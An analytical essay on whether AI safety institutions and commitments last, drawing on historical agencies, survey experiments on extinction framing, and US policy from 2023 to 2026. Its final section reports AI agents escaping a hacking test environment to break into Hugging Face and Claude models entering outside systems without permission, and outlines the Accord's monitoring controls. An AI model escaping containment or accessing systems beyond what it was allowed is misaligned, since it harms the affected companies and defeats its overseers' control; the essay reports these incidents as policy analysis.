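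A 1988 Medicare law lasted only 16 months. It insured elderly Americans against catastrophic medical bills but made them start paying premiums at once for benefits that would come later. They protested, and Congress repealed the law, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform* recounts. Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), studies such backlashes more generally and traces them to policies that impose losses, overreach or challenge arrangements that people value.

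AI safety has the same timing problem as the Medicare law, since the costs come now and the benefits come later, if anyone notices them at all. The future generations in Bostrom's calculation cannot lobby for it. An institute without legal powers provokes little backlash because it takes nothing away from anyone, but it may also create few defenders. The most likely defenders are officials who use its expertise, researchers who depend on its grants, and developers who want free testing or a government's good opinion. Developers would be the most powerful of these, but relying on them would deepen existing doubts about an institute's independence.

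### The arms control agency

The 2023 extinction statement compared AI with nuclear war and pandemics. The United States had a dedicated body for each, and their histories allow a rough test of these ideas.

President John F. Kennedy told the United Nations in September 1961 that mankind must put an end to war or war would put an end to mankind. The Berlin Wall had gone up the month before, and the Soviet Union had just resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The day after the speech, Kennedy signed the act that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Its director advised the president and the secretary of state, and its staff represented arms control within the government separately from the diplomats and the armed forces. The agency ran negotiations, including those for the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and studied how to verify that other countries kept their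 promises.

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency lasted 38 years, nearly four times the median in Lewis's data. Public fear of nuclear war fell after the partial test ban of 1963 and rose again in the early 1980s, but the agency's influence followed the president's wishes more closely than it followed public fear. The law created the post of director but let the president choose and dismiss the director. After some senators complained that the 1972 arms agreements had favoured Moscow, the Nixon administration replaced much of the agency's leadership and cut its budget by about a third. Under Ronald Reagan, when fear was at its highest in two decades, officials who doubted the value of arms control ran the agency.

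The agency closed after the Cold War, when it had about 250 staff and a budget of roughly $40 million a year. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, and Senator Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, proposed folding the agency and two others into the State Department to save money and reduce duplication. President Clinton resisted, then accepted part of the plan in April 1997, days before the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Helms opposed. Observers widely took the timing as a sign that Clinton had traded the agency for the treaty. Congress passed the merger in 1998, and in 1999 the agency, in Lewis's words, "lost [its] organizational identity" as the State Department took over its functions.

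The case fits the fading-alarm account in one respect, since Helms could hardly have abolished the agency during the Cuban missile crisis. However, the statute had kept the agency alive through several earlier periods of low alarm. The lack of outside supporters also seems important. Farmers, veterans and defence contractors can all put pressure on a senator, but nobody in Helms's North Carolina depended on an arms control agency. Contrary to Lewis's usual pattern, the agency ended under a president of the same party as its founder, which suggests that a friendly president is not enough when Congress is hostile and the president has a higher priority.

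### The White House pandemic office

The American pandemic office has had a shorter and more interrupted existence. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, President Obama's staff set up a health security unit inside the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and defence staff. No law established the unit, and the first Trump administration disbanded it in 2018. Covid-19 arrived less than two years later and critics attacked that decision, so in 2022 Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a successor, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, and gave it a duty to coordinate the federal response to outbreaks.

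The pandemic preparedness office was created after Covid-19 had killed more than a million Americans. This was a very strong focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible incident that pushes a problem up the political agenda. Yet Congress gave the office no budget of its own. Its first director, the retired general Paul Friedrichs, estimated that it needed $6.8 million to do everything the law required, according to *As bird flu continues to spread, Trump administration sidelines key pandemic preparedness office* (Goodman, CNN, March 2025). Congress never appropriated that sum because it was funding the government through stopgap measures. The office borrowed about 20 people from other agencies, which kept paying their salaries.

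During the 2024 campaign, Donald Trump said he would probably disband the office, arguing that it was expensive and that pandemics are hard to predict. He could not legally do so because Congress had created it, so his administration stopped staffing it instead. The office was empty by mid-2025, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* (2026). Borrowed staff made this easy because they could return to their own agencies without being dismissed.

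The administration kept some pandemic work going. It gave Gerald Parker, a biosecurity specialist, a post on the National Security Council, and the office's outbreak handbook also went to the council. Accounts differ on whether Parker also led the office. NOTUS reports that he did, but Think Global Health, writing six months into the new term, described the office as operating without a director. The move still reduced public access to records. Goodman notes that the public could request the office's records, but the law shields the council's from disclosure.

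In July 2026, with Ebola spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo and measles spreading in the United States, the White House appointed Sara Brenner, a health official on loan from another department, to lead the office. KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* lists her as its director. The former officials who spoke to NOTUS welcomed the appointment but thought the job needed far more than one person.

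The statute clearly forced Trump to neglect the office instead of abolishing it. It also left an empty post for Brenner to fill, but the White House could probably have brought in Brenner without the statute, since it didn't need one to fill its biosecurity post on the council at the same time. The sequence of Ebola, 2018, Covid-19, 2025 and the 2026 outbreaks follows Downs's cycle closely, except that the institution rose and fell with the attention.

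### Britain's Climate Change Committee

Lewis warned that the American findings apply poorly to parliamentary systems, where a majority government can pass or repeal laws fairly easily. Politicians there may do better to deliver benefits early, spread them widely and organise the people who receive them. Britain's Climate Change Committee is therefore a harder test of how well a statute can protect a public body.

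Parliament created the committee through the Climate Change Act of 2008. Campaigners warned of catastrophe, but much of the case for the act rested on a 2006 Treasury review by the economist Nicholas Stern, which argued that cutting emissions would cost far less than letting the climate change. This argument was close to what Corry calls the logic of risk. The act set a long-term target for emissions and required governments to set a cap, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period. The committee recommends each cap and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers may reject a recommended cap but must explain why, and they must respond to the annual report. The committee costs a few million pounds a year and has a few dozen staff.

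The Climate Change Committee's first serious test came in 2010, when a Conservative-led coalition replaced Labour and set out to close public bodies to save money. Two older environmental advisers, the Sustainable Development Commission and the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, lost their funding and closed in 2011. The committee survived, and unlike them it had been set up by an act of Parliament. The law was not the only difference, because the Conservatives had voted for the act in 2008, when it passed the Commons by 463 votes to 3. The committee had both a statute and cross-party support from the start, and each probably made the other more useful.

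Later governments quarrelled with the committee but worked within its framework, and in 2019 Theresa May's government adopted its advice to aim for net zero emissions by 2050. The act also gave outside groups legal targets to enforce. Environmental organisations took ministers to the High Court, which ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful. The committee cannot compel ministers to act, but unlike most advisory bodies, it has supporters who can ask a court to hold the government to the targets it helped to set.

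The committee kept its role after Labour returned to power in 2024, but the old cross-party consensus has gone. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, and Reform UK, which was then leading the national polls, also opposes net zero. Neither party can repeal the act from opposition, and the next general election is not due until 2029. If either wins, it could abolish both the act and the committee with a simple majority in Parliament. Patashnik's theory suggests that the most effective defenders would then be the companies that have invested in wind farms and electric cars, rather than people who remember the speeches of 2008.

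### Separating the words from the law

In these cases, how long an institution lasted did not depend consistently on the rhetoric used to found it. Kennedy spoke of the end of mankind, and his agency lasted 38 years. The pandemic office grew out of a real disaster and was empty about two years after it opened. The Climate Change Committee, which owed more to economic forecasts, still operates, while the Office of Technology Assessment, which was not founded on fear, closed after 23 years.

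The histories of four bodies in two countries are not enough to rule out an effect of framing. People remember these bodies partly because of how they ended, and they differ in subject, legal form, funding and luck. Existential language might have lengthened or shortened the life of Kennedy's agency by five years without making its history look much different.

Framing could also affect durability through an institution's design, and this effect is harder to isolate. An alarming speech may persuade legislators to pass a statute while they are still paying attention, so the rhetoric would deserve some of the credit for the law's protection. It may equally hurry them into creating an office without planning how to fund it, as Congress did after Covid-19. A researcher who compared only institutions with the same legal footing would miss both effects.

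The British closures of 2010 come nearest to a fair comparison, because one government judged three environmental advisory bodies at the same time and kept the one with a statute. Since the three covered similar subjects, the closures offer some evidence about the effect of law, but not about framing. Testing the effect of framing would require bodies with similar powers and budgets that were founded on different accounts of the same danger and then faced the same change of government. Lewis's list of 426 agencies might include some, but someone would first have to record how the founders of each had justified it.

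## How does the public respond to warnings of extinction?

Presidents and legislators decided what happened to the American arms control agency and the White House pandemic office while most voters paid little attention. Warnings of extinction could still affect an AI institute through the public if they made people want such a body or object when a government weakened it. Researchers and pollsters have asked people a great deal about AI since 2023, but mostly about whether they worry, which is weak evidence of whether they would defend an institute.

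### Concern, salience and support

An alarming account of AI might change how worried people say they are about it (concern), how much weight they give it against other issues, for example when choosing a candidate (salience), and whether they favour a particular policy or public body (support). These are separate, so a voter could believe that AI may end humanity but vote on the price of petrol, and have no opinion on the budget of the government's AI testing centre because they have never heard of it.

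Many people agree with warnings of extinction in surveys, but saying yes to a worrying statement is easy. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reported that 47.9 per cent of participants in a 2023 American survey agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". In the same survey, 57.2 per cent agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so some participants must have agreed with both statements.

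The survey also shows that this format measures salience poorly. In it, 72.4 per cent agreed that AI safety is "one of the most important issues in the world today". Yet Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in January 2026, although AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement also varies between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites, for comparison, earlier polls in which 70 per cent of American voters and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed. Neither group had to give anything up to agree, since people can call the risk a global priority without dropping any other priority.

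### What alarming headlines change

A common complaint about extinction warnings is that they draw attention away from harms such as biased software and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with three online experiments run in 2024 on 10,800 people. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not present a convenient result afterwards as the one they had expected.

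Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In February they judged whether AI was capable of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in May they asked separately about its likelihood over the next ten years and its impact if it occurred. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

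The table shows how much the catastrophic headlines changed participants' answers, in points on the response scale. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted upwards because testing dozens of hypotheses will turn up some differences by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
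| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
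| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is six or seven per cent of the scale's range, a modest shift for people who had just read five alarming stories in a row. On the ten-point scale, the shift was about half as large as a share of the range and could be due to chance.

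Six of the seven ratings of present harms rose, though mostly by amounts that could be due to chance. If talk of extinction distracted people, the ratings should have fallen. Only the rating of impact in May did, by 0.42 points, the largest change in the table. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June, the rating rose slightly. Based on its p-value, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect therefore remains possible, but one as large as May's looks unlikely.

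Whatever they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms (bias, misinformation and job losses) than a catastrophe, and thought these harms were more likely to happen. A University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, describes people as much more worried about the present. That slightly overstates the result, because participants mainly doubted that a catastrophe would happen and rated its impact about the same as that of present harms.

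The equal impact ratings fit poorly with Bostrom's argument, which depends on extinction being so much worse than any other loss that it matters even if it is very unlikely. A scale that stops at ten cannot record a loss a million times greater than another, so the ratings may be equal because of the scale's limit. Still, they are no evidence that ordinary readers reason as Bostrom does, and a politician who relies on the size of the loss to persuade voters may find that they discount it as improbable.

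Critics of existential framing worry about its effect on governments as well as on individuals' opinions. An institute with a fixed budget that hires another biosecurity specialist has less to spend on studying bias, even if the public worries equally about both. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured individuals' opinions, so they provide no evidence about that trade-off.

### Which messages people say they would act on

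People can become more concerned without acting, so campaigners want to know which warnings would make someone sign a petition or write to a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) investigates this question. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI's risks. Their co-authors came from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. All of them take extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. Their result counts against the message that first persuaded them, which is a reason to trust it, but they also had a strategy to promote.

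Researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling on each screen. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), stops people from rating everything highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times.

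Each theme's score was the average for its three messages, and a message scored around zero if people picked it as best about as often as worst. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Inequality, mental health and existential risk all did poorly, with existential risk last.

The abstract says that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", though in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Three messages are also a small sample of any theme. Without one badly received line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, the mental health theme would have averaged about zero. Better-written messages about extinction might likewise have been more persuasive.

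The results also depend on how the researchers divided up the themes. A model that helps someone make a pathogen falls under their weapons of mass destruction theme, but the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement listed AI-made bioweapons among their worries. Some of what people mean by existential risk therefore ranked in the middle of the table under another heading.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the low score. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. Their own material counts against the first explanation, because the AI stories that drew the most public interest concerned teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with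 chatbots. Parents can easily imagine the victims of those stories, which suggests that the lack of a personal connection to extinction matters more than the fear of death.

Jobs were the winning theme, but people in focus groups rarely thought of their worry about jobs as political. They cared a great deal about their jobs, yet often felt that retraining was their own responsibility. Survey respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything.

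### Why the two studies agree

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raise concern, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction messages rank last. These findings are compatible because the first study compared people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing, and the second compared messages with one another. An extinction warning can move someone slightly and still move them less than a warning about a chatbot their daughter uses. In both studies, people gave more weight to harms close to their own lives.

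MaxDiff measures only the relative strength of themes, so one had to finish last. Because every group in the message test saw a message, the result cannot show whether an extinction appeal makes people less willing to act than no message would. The study gives campaigners a reason to lead with jobs or children, but it is not evidence that extinction warnings backfire.

The Zurich experiments have the opposite gap. They include a control group, so they can show that a message had an effect, but a quarter-point increase in someone's rating of AI's capability doesn't show whether that person would rank AI above health care as a priority.

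### What Americans wanted from government in 2026

The large American polls of 2026 mostly asked about regulation and data centres, and seldom about extinction. The most informative is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed largely the same people twice. It asked 1,330 adults in February and March, and 1,320 in June and July, whether "the government has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" on AI regulation.

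| Share of each group (per cent) | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little regulation, spring | 65 | 77 | 61 | 53 |
| Too little regulation, summer | 68 | 80 | 61 | 58 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area, spring | 49 | 57 | 51 | 39 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area, summer | 61 | 69 | 53 | 54 |
| Expect AI to affect the country badly over ten years, summer | 39 | 41 | 46 | 36 |

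Majorities of both parties wanted more AI regulation, although support was 22 points higher among Democrats than Republicans in the summer. Support rose slightly between the two survey waves, but the change could be due to chance. Opposition to local data centres, by contrast, grew by almost 12 points in four months. It rose by 15 points among Republicans, becoming their majority view.

Annenberg also asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life, which did not include human survival. The largest share, 69 per cent, expected harm to privacy, followed by 61 per cent for children's safety online and 58 per cent for jobs. Medical research was the only area where more people expected benefit than harm.

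Other pollsters got higher numbers with friendlier wording. A Quinnipiac University poll in September found that 91 per cent of adults considered AI guardrails important, and that 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, 81 per cent of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred "regulatory guardrails" to no regulation, which only 6 per cent chose. The institute campaigns for regulation, and its question had no option for people who think the present rules are about right. Annenberg offered that option and 22 per cent chose it, so its figure of 68 per cent is probably more accurate.

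In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, reported that 64 per cent of American adults thought developers should not build superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Because that figure combines people who want a safety test first with people who want a permanent prohibition, it is good evidence that the public would accept strict conditions but weak evidence that most people want a ban.

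Academic researchers have not always distinguished between dangers either. The questionnaire for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of attitudes to regulation, first asks people to rate AI on a seven-point scale as "an opportunity or a risk to human society". People who fear unemployment and people who fear extinction could therefore give the same answer.

Voters had not yet divided along party lines on AI policy. In July 2026, 51 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on it. This could help an AI safety institute, because neither party's voters are hostile to it as a group. It also makes current support less certain, since many voters take their views on unfamiliar subjects from the party they already back, and party leaders have not settled on a position.

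### Where AI ranked in the November 2026 elections

The share of voters who call AI an important issue depends on how pollsters ask the question. In May, Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts to choose "the most important issue that Congress should make a top priority" (*Navigating the Battlefield Toplines*, 2026). One per cent chose AI, the same share as housing. In October, AP-NORC let people name as many issues as they liked. EconoTimes reports that 35 per cent included AI among the most important for their vote, compared with 85 per cent for the economy and 69 per cent for health care.

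Both figures are accurate. People who can tick every box can include AI without leaving out another concern, but people who must choose one issue will pick AI only if they rank it above their grocery bill. The single-choice question is closer to voting, because one ballot has to stand for all of a voter's opinions.

After the vote, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI came last among the things that drove people's choices, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet when his firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In another survey, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), the economy came first, with about four voters in ten, and the state of democracy second, with about three in ten. In July, the Pew Research Center's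 *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) reported that economic issues were also what people most wanted local candidates to talk about.

Data centres are the exception. They were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted for Republican candidates. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, told Mills's *Newsweek* panel that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, though Mamo had not seen their private polling.

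Voters gave practical reasons for opposing data centres, including electricity bills, water and pollution. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that the share of Americans "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41 to 53 per cent in a year, with Democrats driving much of the increase. Some people objected to data centres as a stand-in for AI in general. Mamo heard voters complain that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. They meant control over their own lives, but a pollster who asked them about "loss of control" could easily mistake their answer for a fear of runaway machines.

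Unlike a data centre, a testing institute does not raise anyone's electricity bill, and few people would notice if it closed. In *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), Punchbowl News' spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6 per cent expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues. These staff help to write budgets, and most saw little electoral reason to protect an AI body. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that lobbyists and officials have the most influence over an issue when the public ranks it low.

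### Would anyone defend an institute?

No published experiment appears to test whether the framing of AI risk changes people's willingness to fund a particular AI safety institution, or to keep it under a new government. Hoes and Gilardi came closest, with questionnaires that covered support for AI policies and for a petition on responsible development, and recorded whether people signed it. But their article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would prompt people to act, but did not link the action to any institution.

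People who support regulation in general may not support a particular institution. The 68 per cent of Americans who told Annenberg that the government had done too little might want more money for the American testing centre, or they might equally see a centre without legal powers as an example of doing too little and want something tougher in its place. Mills reported that Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, called after the midterms for a dedicated agency able to evaluate AI systems before their release. Many of the 68 per cent would probably agree with him, but they could do so without defending any body that exists now.

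It is also unclear how long the effects of a warning last. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinion in a single session and report no follow-up. The Harvard survey of March 2026 questioned people before and after a public talk on AI and existential risk, so it can show the talk's immediate effect on an audience that chose to attend, but not whether that effect lasted. Research on other subjects gives little reason to expect lasting effects. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that the effects of a political message tend to decay within weeks, and that people who hear competing messages at different times mostly follow the latest one. This could weaken the effect of a warning, since an institute's opponents will usually have the chance to respond after it.

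Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the 2023 statement appeared and hardly changed during the Bletchley summit that November. Searches about AI and suicide rose much more in August 2025, after news of a Californian teenager's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose as well. The researchers caution that search data are volatile and do not predict lasting political action, so even the stronger reaction may have faded.

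Views about AI itself are steadier than this. When Annenberg interviewed the same people twice, their answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. A single headline would therefore have to shift opinions that people have already partly formed.

The missing step would not be difficult to test. Researchers could describe a real institute to several thousand people and vary only its stated purpose, telling some that it exists to prevent extinction, others that it stops terrorists from making weapons, and others that it checks products for faults. They could then ask everyone to divide a fixed budget between the institute and other priorities, such as border security and hospitals, and tell them six months later that a new government wanted to close the institute.

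## How quickly did existential warnings produce commitments, and which ones held?

Governments can act on a warning well before most voters have an opinion about it. They seemed to do so in 2023, when the American and British governments and the leading AI companies all made promises about AI safety within about five months of the extinction statement. In 2026 a different American administration secured more promises after AI agents had broken into other companies' computers. Comparing the two episodes helps show how much of the speed in 2023 came from the warnings, and how much quick commitments still matter a few years later.

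### Five months in 2023

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on 30 May 2023. Within days Sunak assured the public that his government was looking carefully at reports of existential risk, and on 7 June Britain announced that it would host a summit on AI safety. On 21 July, 52 days after the statement, seven companies made a joint pledge at the White House. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, 153 days after the statement, and the summit opened at Bletchley Park two days later.

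The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September and Apple the following year. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts test models before release, to protect the files that contain a trained model, to help users recognise AI-generated content, and to publish what their models could and could not do. They agreed to test for dangers ranging from biological weapons to a model's ability to copy itself, so the pledge covered some of the concerns behind the extinction statement. It also covered bias and privacy. It set no deadlines and no penalty for breaking it.

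Biden's order had more force because it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some authority over industry for national defence. It required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time, and to hand over the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave.

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed, but neither took on any obligation beyond further talks.

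### Did the warnings move anyone?

The dates fit the claim that alarm produced the commitments, but some of the work had started before the statement appeared. On 24 May, six days earlier, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting says they discussed existential threats. Sunak therefore heard the warning in private from people who were about to sign the public version. Officials had probably begun planning the summit by then too, because it was announced only eight days after the statement. Extinction warnings plausibly had some influence on Sunak, but the statement itself may have added only publicity.

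The American evidence that existential warnings produced commitments is weaker. Vice President Kamala Harris had met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May, almost four weeks before the statement, to press them on the safety of their products. The company pledge came 78 days after that meeting. Biden opened the October order by warning of fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security, but not of extinction. The order defined the models it covered partly by their potential to evade human control, so somebody involved in drafting it took loss of control seriously. Harris then argued in a London speech, on the day the Bletchley summit opened, that harms already under way also feel existential to the people who suffer them, such as an elderly person who loses health cover because of a faulty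 algorithm.

There is little testimony about Biden's own motives. Bruce Reed, a senior aide, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a villainous AI while at Camp David and had found more to worry about. Reed was promoting a new policy and had reason to tell a good story, and his account can't separate the film's influence from that of Geoffrey Hinton's warnings.

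In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The call mentioned extinction, and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as they had the 2023 statement. Two months later President Trump issued an order meant to clear away state AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the order as part of an effort to beat China in AI. The comparison with 2023 is rough, because the institute wanted a ban, while any government could agree with the 2023 statement without giving anything up. But it suggests that warnings speed up politicians who are already inclined to act and have little effect on others.

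### What was left of the 2023 commitments

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the notes to the US Code. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring regular reports from developers, but had not finished it. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the new administration called the order's requirements for companies "unnecessarily burdensome", and the 2024 Republican platform had promised repeal on the grounds that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Technology trade groups had also threatened to challenge the order, NOTUS reported. Its origin with a rival president and some companies' dislike of it would probably have been enough to end it, so the repeal doesn't show that talk of extinction doomed it.

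The companies meant to keep their own pledge until regulation covered the same ground, and no president could revoke it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was just over half the available points. OpenAI scored highest, and most of the companies scored zero on protecting their model files. The security scores may be too low, since a company could protect its files well and say little about it. Even so, the overall results are poor for a pledge enforced only by publicity.

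Two looser agreements, which the American institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, lasted better. They let the institute's staff test models before release, and they survived the change of government. In May 2026 the Commerce Department added Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department had renegotiated the older agreements to match the priorities of Trump's AI action plan, so they continued, but not on their original terms.

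The other arrangement is the safety policy, a document in which a company describes how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. Companies began publishing these in September 2023, and 20 eventually promised to have one. Twelve had one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Each company can rewrite its policy at any time.

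The commitment with the most legal force was the first to end. The weaker ones probably survived because they required little of the companies and sometimes helped them. A developer that lets the government test its model gets free expertise and a friendlier regulator. This fits Patashnik's account, in which reforms last when somebody benefits from them, although four or five commitments are too few to establish a pattern.

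### From the July break-in to the Accord

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. This was a focusing event in the sense used for Covid-19, though it did far less damage. It was also a small, real case of something that people had until then mostly warned about. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, and by late September Anthropic had reported four in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

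Only weeks after the break-in, the government finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Trump had ordered it on 2 June with a 60-day deadline, so the break-in cannot have been the reason for it. The administration's attitude had changed that spring, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos model alarmed intelligence officials with its ability to find flaws in software, NOTUS reported. Until then the administration had been "systematically dismantling" Biden's safety efforts, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

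Even then, Trump cancelled a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he feared the order would "get in the way" of America's lead, according to Newsday. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that senior aides persuaded him he could not put off a framework indefinitely. By the time he signed, the period for government review had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico calling the change the AI industry's "latest victory".

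The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". The tests that inform this decision are secret. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

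*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials met the 1 August deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a test of models' hacking abilities. On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies reviewed it at the White House, where officials said it would not apply for now to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. CBS News found that the text was still unpublished on 10 September, and outsiders could not tell from the public record whether any company had followed it.

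"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes two events in June, before the break-in. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model endangers national security. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it was using and called for clear rules in place of shifting instructions.

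On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. They agreed that companies should have four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems;
2. an internal team that checks these controls;
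3. an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports.

According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The signatories acknowledged that laws might eventually follow. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the companies' acceptance of responsibility as an achievement in itself. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 pledge but were not among the Accord's six signatories.

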